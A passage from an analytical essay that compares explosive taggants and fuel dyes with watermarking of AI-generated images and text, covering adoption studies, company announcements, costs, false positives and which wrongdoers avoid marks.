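Goex blamed taggants for the explosion, saying that some of the scrap contained 3M chips and that it had started in much the same way as the reaction in its booster tests. Aerospace replied that the factory had held no tagged booster material, and that the small amounts Goex described could not have started an explosion because the tests had used far higher concentrations.

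The Office of Technology Assessment did not know whether the scrap contained taggants. It also knew of no experiments on small amounts of taggant in a mixture of TNT and RDX, so it could not say whether Goex's explanation was possible. The cause was still in dispute when its study went to press. Better records of the scrap and a few laboratory tests might have settled the dispute, which is a good reason to do such work before a mandate.

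### Swiss batch codes

Switzerland first required a separate code for each batch, showing the type of explosive and where and when it was made. Manufacturers found this too difficult, and after two years the Swiss adopted the present system, in which each manufacturer uses a single code that changes every six months or after 150 tons. In the Office of Technology Assessment's most detailed American scheme, a batch was 10,000 pounds, so a Swiss code can cover more than 30 times as much explosive.

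The National Research Council did not explain exactly what went wrong. Presumably the manufacturers had to clear old chips out of their machinery each time the code changed, keep scrap from one batch out of the next, and match more records to more codes. Switzerland should have been an easy place to do this, with only three manufacturers, a short list of products and no mining industry. Given the Swiss experience, ATF's hope of a new code for every shift in American factories looks optimistic.

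Codes on packages and matching sales records helped ATF complete 240 traces in 1995, so keeping track of batches was not the obstacle in the United States. Printing a new code on a wrapper is much easier than mixing one into the explosive.

The simpler Swiss code no longer shows investigators what type of explosive the bomber used, which would be useful to know when the blast leaves no other residue. But manufacturers have been able to keep using it. The National Academies reported that the Swiss had put the chips into more than 50,000 tons of explosives in 12 years.

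Importers must comply too. The Zurich laboratory receives a sample of each type of explosive, foreign or domestic, whenever its code changes, and keeps the samples and records for 15 years. The original law also mentioned detonators, but nobody tried to tag them, and the National Research Council expected the Swiss to exempt them.

### Obligations under the plastic explosives convention

Manufacturers have less to do under the 1991 convention, because they add one of a few listed chemicals and no code. ICAO's text puts the duties on states, which must prevent anyone from making unmarked plastic explosives on their territory or moving them across their borders.

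Once the convention takes effect in a country, the government has three years to make sure civilian owners use up, destroy or mark their existing unmarked explosives. Military and police forces have 15 years. For the first countries to join, those periods ended in June 2001 and June 2013. The convention exempts explosives already built into authorised weapons, and small amounts for research, forensic work and training people to use detectors.

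A commission of 15 to 19 experts reviews the technology and can propose changes to the list of markers. A change takes effect unless five or more countries object within 90 days. The parties used this procedure to raise the DMNB minimum tenfold in 2005. A manufacturer has to meet the minimum only at the time of manufacture, so a single measurement is enough to check compliance.

The convention has no inspectors, and governments report to ICAO on their own measures, so its text is poor evidence of how faithfully every factory complies. The evidence that manufacturers accept the rule is better. The Institute of Makers of Explosives and the National Mining Association both opposed identification taggants, but they told the National Research Council's committee that they endorsed detection markers in plastic explosives. Probably much of the reason is that the marker applies to a narrow group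 of products and gives makers no codes to manage.

### Image generators before the law

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, measured how many AI image generators already marked their output. They chose 50 popular systems through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They asked each for at least two pictures, including one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the companies' documentation and any public code, and checked the pictures for metadata, watermarks and visible labels.

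Only 19 of the 50 systems used a machine-readable mark, and five of those did so on only some of their pictures. The results differed greatly by type of company:

| Type of system | Tested | Any machine-readable mark | Mark on only some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App that gets its pictures from another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
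| App that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the marks were also fragile. Of the 19 systems, 11 relied on metadata without an invisible watermark, and social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Even if a company marked every picture and its users posted them with no intention to deceive, few people who saw the pictures online could check them. Only Google's Gemini used both metadata and a watermark, the combination that the EU's code of practice now requires of signatories.

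Visible labels were even rarer. Nine systems added them, and five of these let users remove them by ticking a box or paying. The companies that charged for removal might resist a strict rule partly because they sell unlabelled pictures.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many small apps produced unmarked pictures even though the company that made the underlying model had a mark available. The EU's duty to mark had not yet begun, so the study is good evidence of what companies did when marking was voluntary, but it did not test compliance. It may also have missed some marks, because the researchers could look for a watermark only when its maker had published a detector or described it.

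### Announcements since August 2026

The largest companies have done more since then. In 2025, ChatGPT's pictures carried signed metadata but no watermark that the researchers could find. In May 2026 OpenAI also began adding Google's SynthID watermark, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Anyone can check a picture on OpenAI's website.

Text has been harder to mark. According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, OpenAI's research had found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use the product less if it had a text watermark, before the company shelved its earlier one in 2024. OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The company's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

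OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, only in the EU. Companies that use its models through its API, which lets other software call them, can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

OpenAI also published test results for a detector set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics. The company has therefore met the demand for a mark, but the mark works much better on some kinds of writing than on others.

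Anthropic marks output worldwide by default, including when people use its models through its API or through cloud companies. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company chose worldwide marking partly because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December 2026, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including updated older ones. The watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a user changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are, because less randomness leaves fewer word choices that can carry the watermark.

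These announcements show that large companies can mark their output within a few months of a legal deadline. They are weaker evidence about the whole industry, because most come from the companies themselves and the small apps in the 2025 study have attracted much less attention. The grace period for existing systems has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how regulators will treat companies that fall short. Regulators may have trouble reaching many of these companies, since only three of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through Google and the App Store came from providers listed in an EU country.

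### Does a watermark harm the text?

Gunpowder makers feared that a foreign substance would spoil their product, and some writers have the same fear about watermarks. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to a tool that would "sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues to a text's origin. The article had accepted Anthropic's claim that the watermark changed nothing, and so held the company to that strict standard.

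The evidence that watermarks are harmless is much stronger than the 1980 evidence that taggants were harmless in gunpowder. When Google compared marked and unmarked Gemini answers, users rated them equally. This was a paired test much like those on dynamite, but far larger. Anthropic, which uses a version of the same watermarking method, says that people in a controlled study saw no difference in quality when they compared marked and unmarked answers side by side.

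Average ratings could hide a small loss in quality that only a careful writer would notice. The blogger Sean Goedecke gives a better reason to think that newer watermarks don't reduce quality, which is that they only replace randomness the model uses anyway. Simpler watermarks change the odds of each word, and their strength can vary, much like the amount of taggant in an explosive.

An unsuitable mark is more dangerous in gunpowder than in text. The gunpowder Herco reacted with 3M's marking chip, which would have endangered the person holding the gun. Lawmakers therefore could not safely have required marks in gunpowder before they were tested with every kind. When a watermark does not suit a text, as in mathematics or computer code, the mark is usually weak and the text undamaged. Lawmakers can safely require watermarks before anyone has tested them on every kind of writing, provided that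 they accept gaps in detection.

### Marks that get lost between companies

The problems that AI companies still have are closer to those of the Swiss batch codes, which failed because they were hard to organise. Software can easily write a different time and identifier into every file at almost no cost, but several companies often work on the same product, and any of them can drop the mark.

A company that sells a chatbot under its own name has the legal duty to mark the output, even if the chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. OpenAI's API gives that company an option to mark the output, but a small firm may not know the option exists or may prefer unmarked text. Anthropic's default avoids this problem. The problem doesn't arise with dynamite, because anyone who buys the cartridges gets the taggants with them.

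Marking only in one region also leaves a gap. If an American uses ChatGPT to write an article and a German reads it, OpenAI's approach may leave the text unmarked. Switzerland required taggants in imported explosives, but nobody checks text at a border.

Reading the marks is also an organisational problem. The Swiss laboratory holds samples and records for every manufacturer, so it can read all their codes. No one in the EU yet holds the keys to every company's text watermark, so a journalist with a letter they suspect is AI-written may have to apply separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and others for access to their detectors.

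The Swiss solved their problem by asking for a simpler mark, but Anthropic's text watermark is already about as simple as a mark can be, since it indicates only that Claude was probably involved. Lawmakers could do more by placing the duty on the companies that develop the models. Most of the apps in the 2025 study that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two companies built a lasting watermark into their models, it would reach many apps whose owners would never add one. Both already supplied a watermark with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find it in many of the apps that relied on them.

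## What marking costs and who pays

If lawmakers require the companies that develop AI models to mark output, those companies will be the first to pay for it. There are few figures for what they would pay. The figures for explosives are better, because the American pilot gave the Office of Technology Assessment real factory data for its 1980 estimates. Those estimates depended much more on how lawmakers wrote the rule than on the price of the taggant.

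### Three versions of the American programme

The Office of Technology Assessment priced three versions of a national programme, in 1979 dollars per year:

| | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification code changes with | Each year's production of a product | Each shift's production of a product | Every 10,000 pounds of explosive or 2,000 pounds of gunpowder |
| Machines to find detection taggants | 800 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
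| Blasting agents such as ANFO | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Identification taggants alone | $15 million | $25 million | $215 million |
| Detection taggants alone | $22 million | $25 million | $65 million |
| Both together | $30 million | $45 million | $268 million |

Most of the jump to $268 million comes from ANFO. American users set off about 3.4 billion pounds of it a year, roughly ten times the amount of packaged cap-sensitive explosive. The Office of Technology Assessment expected tagging to cost 5.5 cents a pound: 2 cents for the identification taggant, half a cent for the detection taggant, 2 cents in the factory and 1 cent for records. For 3.4 billion pounds, that comes to $187 million a year.

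Without ANFO, the high programme would have cost $81 million, $36 million more than the baseline. The extra detection machines, at about $4,600 each per year, account for some $16 million of the difference, and more frequent code changes for most of the rest. According to one large manufacturer's figures, a new code every 10,000 to 12,000 pounds would cost the factory 4 cents per pound of explosive, compared with 0.6 cents for a new code each day and 0.3 cents for a new code each year.

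Manufacturers feared that if the law allowed no mixing between batches, stopping the line at each change of code would cut their output by up to 15 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed a cheap remedy in which factories could keep using mixed scrap if they added a special chip to it. Investigators who found that chip would know to ignore any other codes found with it.

### The industry's $700 million

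The Institute of Makers of Explosives told the Senate that identification taggants alone would cost about $700 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated $214 million for the same programme. The institute used 3M's price of $200 a pound for taggant chips from its small pilot plant, while the Office of Technology Assessment used $55 a pound, based on 3M's quotation for mass production. The institute also included $291 million in fees for reserving codes, which 3M did not intend to charge if Congress required taggants.

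ATF's contractor, the Aerospace Corporation, estimated that both kinds of taggant would cost about $48 million. It left out ANFO, which ATF planned to exempt, but the Senate bill covered "any explosive material", so the industry had some reason to include ANFO in its own estimates. Much of the public disagreement about cost was therefore about what the bill meant. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the cost would probably be reasonable only if the law required regulators to weigh it against the benefit to the police.

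### The price per pound

The National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998), a chapter of its bombing report, gives prices from which anyone can work out the effect on a single product. The finest grade of Microtrace's chip cost $326 a pound. A manufacturer who adds 0.05 per cent by weight uses one pound of chips per ton of explosive, so the taggant costs

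0.0005 × $326 = $0.163 per pound of explosive

The chips would have added 11 per cent to the price of a premium dynamite, which cost $1.50 a pound, and 109 per cent to the price of ANFO, which cost 15 cents a pound. The coarser chip that the Swiss used cost $180 a pound and would have added 6 per cent to the price of the dynamite and 60 per cent to that of the ANFO. These figures exclude the cost of mixing and record-keeping.

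At 16.3 cents a pound, adding Microtrace chips to all of America's cap-sensitive explosives would have cost at most about $41 million a year, and adding them to all commercial explosives would have cost more than $800 million. The National Research Council concluded that the cost ruled out the chips at the existing level of threat.

That price probably overstates the cost under a national mandate, because it comes from a list for ordinary customers. Microtrace said that if the United States tagged all its cap-sensitive explosives, the price of one of its other grades would fall by about a third. A similar cut to the finest grade would lower the cost to about 11 cents a pound, which is 7 per cent of the price of dynamite but more than 70 per cent of the price of ANFO. The case against tagging ANFO therefore holds even at the lower price, while the case against tagging dynamite is weaker.

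Detection markers also add proportionally more to the price of cheap explosives. *Improving the Capability to Detect Explosives* (National Research Council, 1998) reports that DMNB added about 40 cents to a pound of C-4, which cost $11 to $20, so the increase was 2 to 4 per cent. The Council's own figure was 1 to 2 per cent, which fits the 20 cents it expected DMNB to add once manufacturers found a cheaper way to make it. Even at that lower price, a tenth of the dose would have added about 20 per cent to an ammonium nitrate explosive costing 10 cents a pound. The treaty on plastic explosives is cheap to follow partly because it covers a small and expensive class of products.

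Introducing DMNB in the United States also had a one-off cost of about $6.1 million. Of this, $4.2 million was spent on choosing and testing it, and the rest on changes to factories, health precautions and research on cheaper production. The $6.1 million would have bought enough DMNB to mark about 15 million pounds of C-4.

### Records, minerals and lawsuits

The mark can be a small part of the cost. Under the baseline programme, smokeless powder would have cost about 71 cents a pound more, although the identification chips in it were worth less than 3 cents. Most of the increase came from new paperwork. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that recording a sale took two minutes and that the average sale was two pounds, so the paperwork would have cost 30 cents a pound in the shop. Dealers' usual markup would then have nearly doubled the cost. Sellers already recorded dynamite sales,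 so the extra paperwork for dynamite would have cost almost nothing.

Taggants could also contaminate what miners dig up. Intel, the Glass Packaging Institute and others wrote to the National Research Council about traces of foreign material from blasting. Copper from detonator wires can already make talc unusable for porcelain tiles, and plastic tubing from detonators sometimes floats to the surface of wet concrete during smoothing. The 3M chip contains iron, but nobody had tested whether it would spoil talc. The American pilot was too short to settle the question, and Switzerland has no mining industry to provide evidence. Neither estimate of the programme's price included this cost, which might have been zero or large.

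Lawsuits were another risk without a cost estimate. Victims' lawyers can use the same taggant that police use to trace an explosive to its maker and seller. The National Research Council expected more claims against these companies, but thought that claimants would struggle to show that a taggant was responsible for injuries a bomber had deliberately caused. The likelier expense was therefore defending more cases.

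### Who would have paid for taggants

The Office of Technology Assessment expected buyers of explosives to pay 81 per cent of the cost of the baseline programme, airline passengers 12 per cent and taxpayers 7 per cent. Packaged high explosives would have cost about 12 per cent more, but the effect on most buyers would have been small. These explosives are a small part of what a mine spends, so operating costs would have risen by about 0.02 per cent at an underground copper mine and by less than 0.2 per cent at a coal mine. On a large dam, they would have risen by about 1 per cent.

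Some buyers could not have passed the cost on. People who load their own cartridges use the powder themselves, although its price rose by just under 8 per cent, which was small compared with what they spend on guns and equipment. A copper mine could not have passed the cost on either, because copper sells at a world price. If Congress had included ANFO, the price of ANFO might have doubled, and an open-pit mine in Utah might have had to leave its poorer ore in the ground.

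ATF counted 23 deaths, 185 injuries and about $17 million of property damage from bombings in 1978. The damage figure was probably too low, but the baseline programme could hardly have paid for itself by preventing property damage. Its value depended on preventing deaths, especially in an airliner bombing.

### Computing costs for AI

An AI watermark needs some extra computing whenever a system writes and whenever someone checks a text, but it uses no raw material. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) rated the main methods on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "expensive". Signed metadata rated "negligible", watermarks "limited" and logging, which needs a large searchable store, "moderate".

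A "limited" cost is one below that of having the model read a passage and work out how likely each word was. As a rough guide to that cost, in April 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral charged on average about $2.30 for a model to read a million tokens and $8 to write them. A thousand essays of 1,000 tokens each make a million tokens, so checking them all for a watermark should cost less than about $2.30 if the cost is rated "limited". This is only a rough ceiling, since the ratings are one expert's judgement and the prices include profit.

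Puccetti also found that marking does not significantly lower the quality of text, which agrees with Google's much larger test on Gemini. The metadata rating, however, assumes that a trusted authority already issues and vouches for the signing keys. It excludes any cost of that system, which Puccetti considered too complex to estimate. As with taggants, the supporting records may cost more than the marking itself.

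### Detectors and false alarms

Under the American plan, airports and government buildings would have had to buy the machines that found detection taggants. Article 50 requires the AI provider to supply the detector as well as the mark, and under the EU code the detector must usually be free of charge. Providers therefore bear a cost that the American plan would have passed on to airline passengers and taxpayers.

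Puccetti suggests that a trusted authority could run a single public service to which people submit a text. The service would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each provider's detector. This would spare users from trying one company after another, but it would multiply false positives. Suppose that 20 detectors each flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given human text is

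1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The service would wrongly flag 18 per cent of human writing. Bringing that back to 1 per cent would require each detector to flag only about one unmarked text in 2,000, and it would then miss more marked texts.

Time spent on false alarms can cost more than the detection equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if airport detection machines gave false alarms on more than about one bag in 2,000, the extra hand searches might cost up to $8.4 million a year. The 1,500 machines in the baseline programme would have cost $6.8 million. A school or newsroom that investigates every flagged text also spends time on false alarms, and AI providers' accounts will not include the cost of that time.

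### Official estimates in the EU

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure is much too broad to put a price on marking. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows that the proposals include changes to rules on data protection, cookie banners and the reporting of cyberattacks, as well as to the AI Act.

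The Delors Centre, a think tank, calls the estimates behind the package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and thinks other effects could outweigh the savings. From industry, the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) argues that overlapping transparency duties and duplicate paperwork raise costs significantly for start-ups and small firms. That is plausible, but it concerns EU digital law in general. The dispute over the $700 million is a good reason to ask what any estimate of marking costs includes.

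### OpenAI and the fear of losing users

For a large AI company, the biggest cost of marking may be lost customers. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year. Staff disagreed about releasing them, because doing so seemed responsible but could hurt the company's income.

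According to Fábrega and colleagues, the company worried about false positives and non-native writers, and also thought users could remove the watermark too easily. They describe the idea that users' dislike of watermarks influenced the decision as speculation. They report that 30 per cent of users in the company's survey were ready to stop using ChatGPT, whereas The Verge reported that these users would use it less. But people do not always do what they say they will in surveys.

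Explosives makers feared losing customers in the same way. One manufacturer told the Office of Technology Assessment that a 5.4 per cent price rise on one product had lost it 6 million pounds of sales. It also thought a rise of 10 cents a pound could send half its customers for packaged slurries (water-based explosives) to ANFO, which ATF planned to leave untagged. The Office doubted that the estimate was objective, since other companies said customers would stay loyal because of the slurries' safety and easy handling. But the example shows how an exemption can draw some lawful customers away from makers of marked goods.

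A company that marks its output loses far fewer users if its competitors have to mark theirs too. OpenAI announced textGrain, its current text watermark, only after Article 50 had begun to apply to its rivals as well. In ChatGPT, it uses the watermark only in the EU, which is consistent with a company that still expects to lose customers by marking output where the law does not bind those rivals.

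### Large and small companies

Explosives makers pay for marking mainly by the pound. About four-fifths of the baseline programme's cost would have gone into the price of explosives, and most of that would have risen with the amount sold. AI companies, by contrast, pay mainly for things they need whatever their size, such as a working watermark, a detector, signing keys, tests and legal advice.

Explosives makers had fixed costs too. The Office of Technology Assessment allowed $2 million for each of the four manufacturers of blasting caps to change its machinery. Spread over 84 million caps a year, that was only 2.5 cents a cap. Start-up costs mattered more for products that sold in small quantities, and the Office thought some gunpowder makers might drop a few powders instead of paying to tag them.

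The evidence for the second half is thinner, because Puccetti's ratings show only that the running cost of a watermark is low. Small firms would still worry about fixed costs. A hypothetical fixed cost of $100,000 a year would equal 0.1 per cent of the income of a company earning $100 million, but 20 per cent of the income of one earning $500,000. The cost of logging, by contrast, grows with the amount the system writes.

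Small companies can avoid some of these fixed costs. A firm that builds on Claude gets Anthropic's text watermark without developing its own. Google and Meta have published code for their watermarks, according to Fábrega and colleagues, although it may differ from what the companies use. Stanciuc reports that about half of the first 190 or so signatories to the EU code were small or recently founded. Many of them signed only the section on visible labels, so this is weak evidence that small firms find watermarking affordable.

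The heaviest burden therefore probably falls on small companies that run their own models or adapt open-weight ones. They have no supplier to mark the output for them, and they must also offer a detector. Puccetti suggests a different kind of mark for open-weight models, but rates it more expensive and less effective than an ordinary watermark. The developer who released the weights has no obligations under Article 50, so the small firm that turned them into a product pays for the marking.

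## Whether the people the rule is aimed at avoid the mark

Marking is worthwhile only if some of the people lawmakers worry about keep using marked goods. Supporters and opponents of taggants disagreed most about whether they would, and the two sides of the AI watermark debate disagree about the same question.

### What the experts disagreed about

The explosives specialists and police whom the Office of Technology Assessment consulted in 1980 largely agreed that a skilled bomber could evade taggants, and the Office described the necessary equipment and knowledge as "not too difficult to obtain". But the explosives industry wanted lawmakers to assume that bombers would use any method available, while the police expected most bombers, including terrorists, not to bother.

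Explosives specialists judged from their knowledge of what is chemically possible, but few of them have met a bomber. The police have met many, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought they based their forecast on the personality and skill of the typical bomber. But the police mostly meet bombers they have caught, who are probably less careful than the rest. Investigators established a motive for only 23 per cent of the bombings that ATF recorded in 1977 and 38 per cent in 1978, so they knew little about many of the people whose behaviour they were predicting.

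The police were also less united than the interviews suggested. About half of those who answered the questionnaire expected unsophisticated bombers to do nothing in response to taggants, and almost 40 per cent expected the same of the most sophisticated. So up to 60 per cent may have expected the most sophisticated bombers to react in some way. Those reactions might not have worked, though, and most ways of avoiding taggants were risky.

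### Four groups of bombers

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated how many significant bombings each of its four groups committed in an average year, using FBI data for 1974 to 1978:

| Group | Bombings a year | Share | Typical bomber | Likely to avoid taggants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 107 | 12% | Highly motivated, works in a group, bombs repeatedly; skill varies | Skilled groups could, at extra risk |
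| Other criminals | 98 | 11% | Anyone from a petty extortionist to a professional killer | Professionals could; petty criminals probably not |
| Mentally disturbed people | 340 | 38% | Often highly motivated but poorly trained; acts alone, usually once | Unlikely |
| Vandals and experimenters | 348 | 39% | Little motivation or training | Unlikely |

These figures are rough, because the Office assumed that bombers with unknown motives fell into the four groups in the same proportions as those with known motives. The "mentally disturbed" group is also broad, since it includes people seeking revenge for a real or imagined wrong.

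If every terrorist and criminal had avoided taggants and nobody else had tried, people who did nothing to avoid them would have committed 688 of the 893 bombings, or 77 per cent, and the police forecast would have been right. But separatist terrorists and the more professional criminals, who are only part of those two groups, committed almost 40 per cent of the bombings that caused casualties or serious damage, so the industry would have been right about many of those.

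Taggants were most promising against mentally disturbed bombers. The police would rarely look for taggants after a vandal's bombing, but bombings by the mentally disturbed could be serious enough to get a thorough investigation, and few of these bombers had the means to avoid a mark. The police chiefs' answers fit this, as almost 60 per cent expected taggants to raise arrests for revenge bombings by more than a quarter, but fewer than 25 per cent expected such a rise for bombings by terrorists and organised crime.

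### Bombs that never had a taggant

A bomber can end up using an unmarked explosive without trying to avoid the mark. Old stock, home-made explosives and supplies from hostile governments would all escape a marking rule, and the National Research Council also listed unmarked military explosives. Of these, only old stock shrinks with time, and how fast it shrinks depends on the product. The Office of Technology Assessment put the useful life of gels and slurries at about six months and that of dynamite at a few years, but gunpowder and detonators last for decades.

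Swiss law exempts military explosives, gunpowder, fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, and ammonium nitrate that blasters turn into ANFO at the borehole from marking. According to the National Research Council, Switzerland had 254 bombings between 1984 and 1994, and investigators recovered taggants after 63 of them, about a quarter.

The lack of taggants in three-quarters of Swiss cases does not show that those bombers evaded the rule. The laboratory may have missed some taggants, and many bombers may have used exempt or home-made material simply because they had it. As a rough guide, about 31 per cent of the American bombs in 1978 whose filler investigators identified contained cap-sensitive explosives, and about 35 per cent contained gunpowder. If Swiss bombers used similar proportions, investigators would have found taggants in fewer than a third of cases even if nobody had tried to avoid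 them.

Where governments control explosives strictly, as in Britain, Ireland and West Germany, committed bombers may make their own. In 1980 almost all bombers in these countries were terrorists. About 85 per cent of West German bombings involved home-made explosives, as did most of those in Britain and Ireland. Most of these bombs still had commercial detonators, so marking detonators might have covered bombs that marking the main charge could not.

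The Office of Technology Assessment was encouraged that strict control seemed to have left no bombers except terrorists, but warned that those terrorists had learned to make their own explosives. The inference that strict control stopped other bombers is the weaker of the two. West Germany had about as many bombings per head as the United States, and all three countries faced organised terrorist campaigns that might have produced the same mix of bombers under looser rules.

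By 1998 no country had followed Switzerland in using the 3M chip. The British told the National Research Council that tagging would add little useful information about their major bombings. Israel's major bombings involved improvised explosives or explosives from states that sponsor terrorism, so tagging commercial products would have helped little. Taggants were therefore least useful in some of the places with the worst bombing problems. They were better suited to a country like the United States, where most bombers were neither organised nor skilled.

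### Fuel dyes

Fuel is a better test of whether a government can defend a mark, because criminals targeted the mark itself. Britain and Ireland tax diesel for farm machinery and some other uses at a reduced rate, and suppliers dye it so that inspectors can recognise it. Criminals known as fuel launderers removed the dye and sold the diesel as road fuel.

Enforcement had already cut this fraud a good deal before the governments changed the marker. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th November 2015* (2015) reproduces a British minister's statement that the illicit share of Northern Ireland's fuel market fell from 26 per cent in 2002 to 8 per cent in 2013–14. Over the same period, the United Kingdom's annual fuel tax losses fell from £1.5 billion to about £100 million.

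In spring 2015 the two governments added a second marker, Accutrace, which is colourless and resists the launderers' usual methods. Investigators found 35 laundering plants in 2014–15 but only 18 between April and December 2015, according to a British tax official quoted by the Northern Ireland Department of Justice. At that rate they would have found 24 in a full year, a fall of about a third. But the count also depends on how hard investigators look, and the minister thought it was too early for a firm verdict.

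Ireland's tax authority, Revenue, has since collected better evidence. Butler (2022), in *National Oil Random Sampling Programme 2020/2021*, reported the results of five rounds of tests on randomly chosen traders:

| Round | Traders tested | Traders with signs of misused fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 197 | 0 |
| 2017 | 212 | 0 |
| 2018 | 198 | 3 |
| 2019 | 232 | 3 |
| 2020–21 | 248 | 4 |

From 2018 the samples also included transport firms. All four cases in the last round were among the 136 fuel sellers, or 3 per cent of that group. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per cent. Butler describes systematic laundering through retail outlets as negligible, which seems slightly too confident, but it is clearly rare. The Irish Farmers Journal reported Revenue's view that its 2015 campaign had "effectively eliminated" the problem and that the new marker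 was a crucial part of the campaign. It is uncertain how much credit the marker deserves, because random testing began only after its introduction and Revenue tightened other controls as well.

The fuel launderers needed marked fuel, because they profited by buying diesel at the low tax rate and selling it at the high one. Unmarked diesel had already been taxed in full, so they had to defeat the mark, and governments could respond with a tougher one and keep testing at the pumps. By contrast, a bomber has no particular reason to want marked dynamite, and the same is true of a deceiver and marked text.

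### Where unmarked AI output comes from

Unmarked AI output comes from open-weight models, from services that do not comply with marking rules, and from compliant services when someone removes the mark. Nobody can yet say reliably how much harmful content comes from each source. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most evidence on harmful AI content comes from databases of reported incidents, not systematic measurement, and that victims are often reluctant to report. But the available evidence does show that different groups of people use different sources.

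The clearest case of deliberate avoidance involves child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, and calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for these offenders. Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against cloud-based services, which run on a company's computers, because they fear the company could trace them. Some forums ban users who try these services.

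These offenders behave as the explosives specialists predicted. They seem to avoid accounts and company records more than watermarks, so a marking rule probably adds little to the existing deterrent. A mark would also do little for the victims because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, such material is harmful even when everyone knows that AI made it.

Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of classmates are closer to the vandals of 1980. Schools in several countries have reported pupils using apps built for the purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a large South Korean case in 2024 in which more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. Most of them probably gave no thought to marks.

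The police argument about taggants does not apply well to such users. A lazy bomber in a country with a mandate would have ended up with tagged dynamite, because lawful dealers sold nothing else. But many of the small apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested did not mark their pictures, so a lazy AI user may end up with unmarked output. Enforcing Article 50 against such apps could matter more than making the largest companies' marks harder to remove.

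Some services are unlikely to comply whatever regulators do, because an operator who already risks prison will hardly worry about a fine for a missing watermark. Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) reports 17 incidents of AI abuse images on one chatbot site on the ordinary web between June and September 2025. Members of the public came across such sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

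### When capable people use mainstream services

Some of the most capable wrongdoers use the largest companies' systems. Bengio and colleagues cite reports from AI developers that government-linked groups had used their models, including one set of accounts that tried to produce content for a covert influence campaign. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a computer intrusion.

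These cases support the police forecast more than the specialists'. The people involved had the skill to run an open-weight model, yet they used a service whose owner could see what they were doing. They may have done so partly for convenience, and probably also for quality. The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open-source models lag several months behind commercial ones, though experts expect the gap to narrow. If it does, capable people will have less reason to risk using a service that marks its output and monitors its users.

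The evidence is biased because a company can report only the misuse it finds on its own service. A propaganda office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines will not appear in any company's report. Marks also would not have helped in all of these cases, since much of what a hacker gets from an AI system is computer code, which the EU's guidelines exempt from marking.

### Watermarks after someone changes the text

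Results on how well watermarks survive alteration vary, but the published figures for text are discouraging. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's text watermark fell to 17 per cent after 25 per cent of the words had changed, far below the rates OpenAI found for unaltered passages about psychology. In a very small test by Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, the detector recognised none of the rewritten texts. Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that skilled people can remove a watermark used on its own, or deceive its detector, especially when the model is open-weight.

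A detection rate of 17 per cent would make a watermark nearly useless against one student with one altered essay. It is less useless against someone who publishes often. Suppose that a platform checks ten altered passages from the same account, that the detector catches each with a probability of 17 per cent, and that the results are independent. The chance that it catches at least one is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

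With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would also flag at least one of ten passages for about 10 per cent of honest writers, which is far too many. But if the platform acts only when two or more passages are flagged, it still catches about 53 per cent of the deceivers and wrongly flags only about 0.4 per cent of the honest writers.

Professional deceivers therefore have more chances than students to make a mistake. The same was true of terrorists and professional criminals, who were the bombers most able to avoid taggants but also the most likely to bomb again. This helps with AI only if a platform can tell that the ten passages came from the same person, and a deceiver can prevent that by using ten accounts.

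### Finding AI music without a mark

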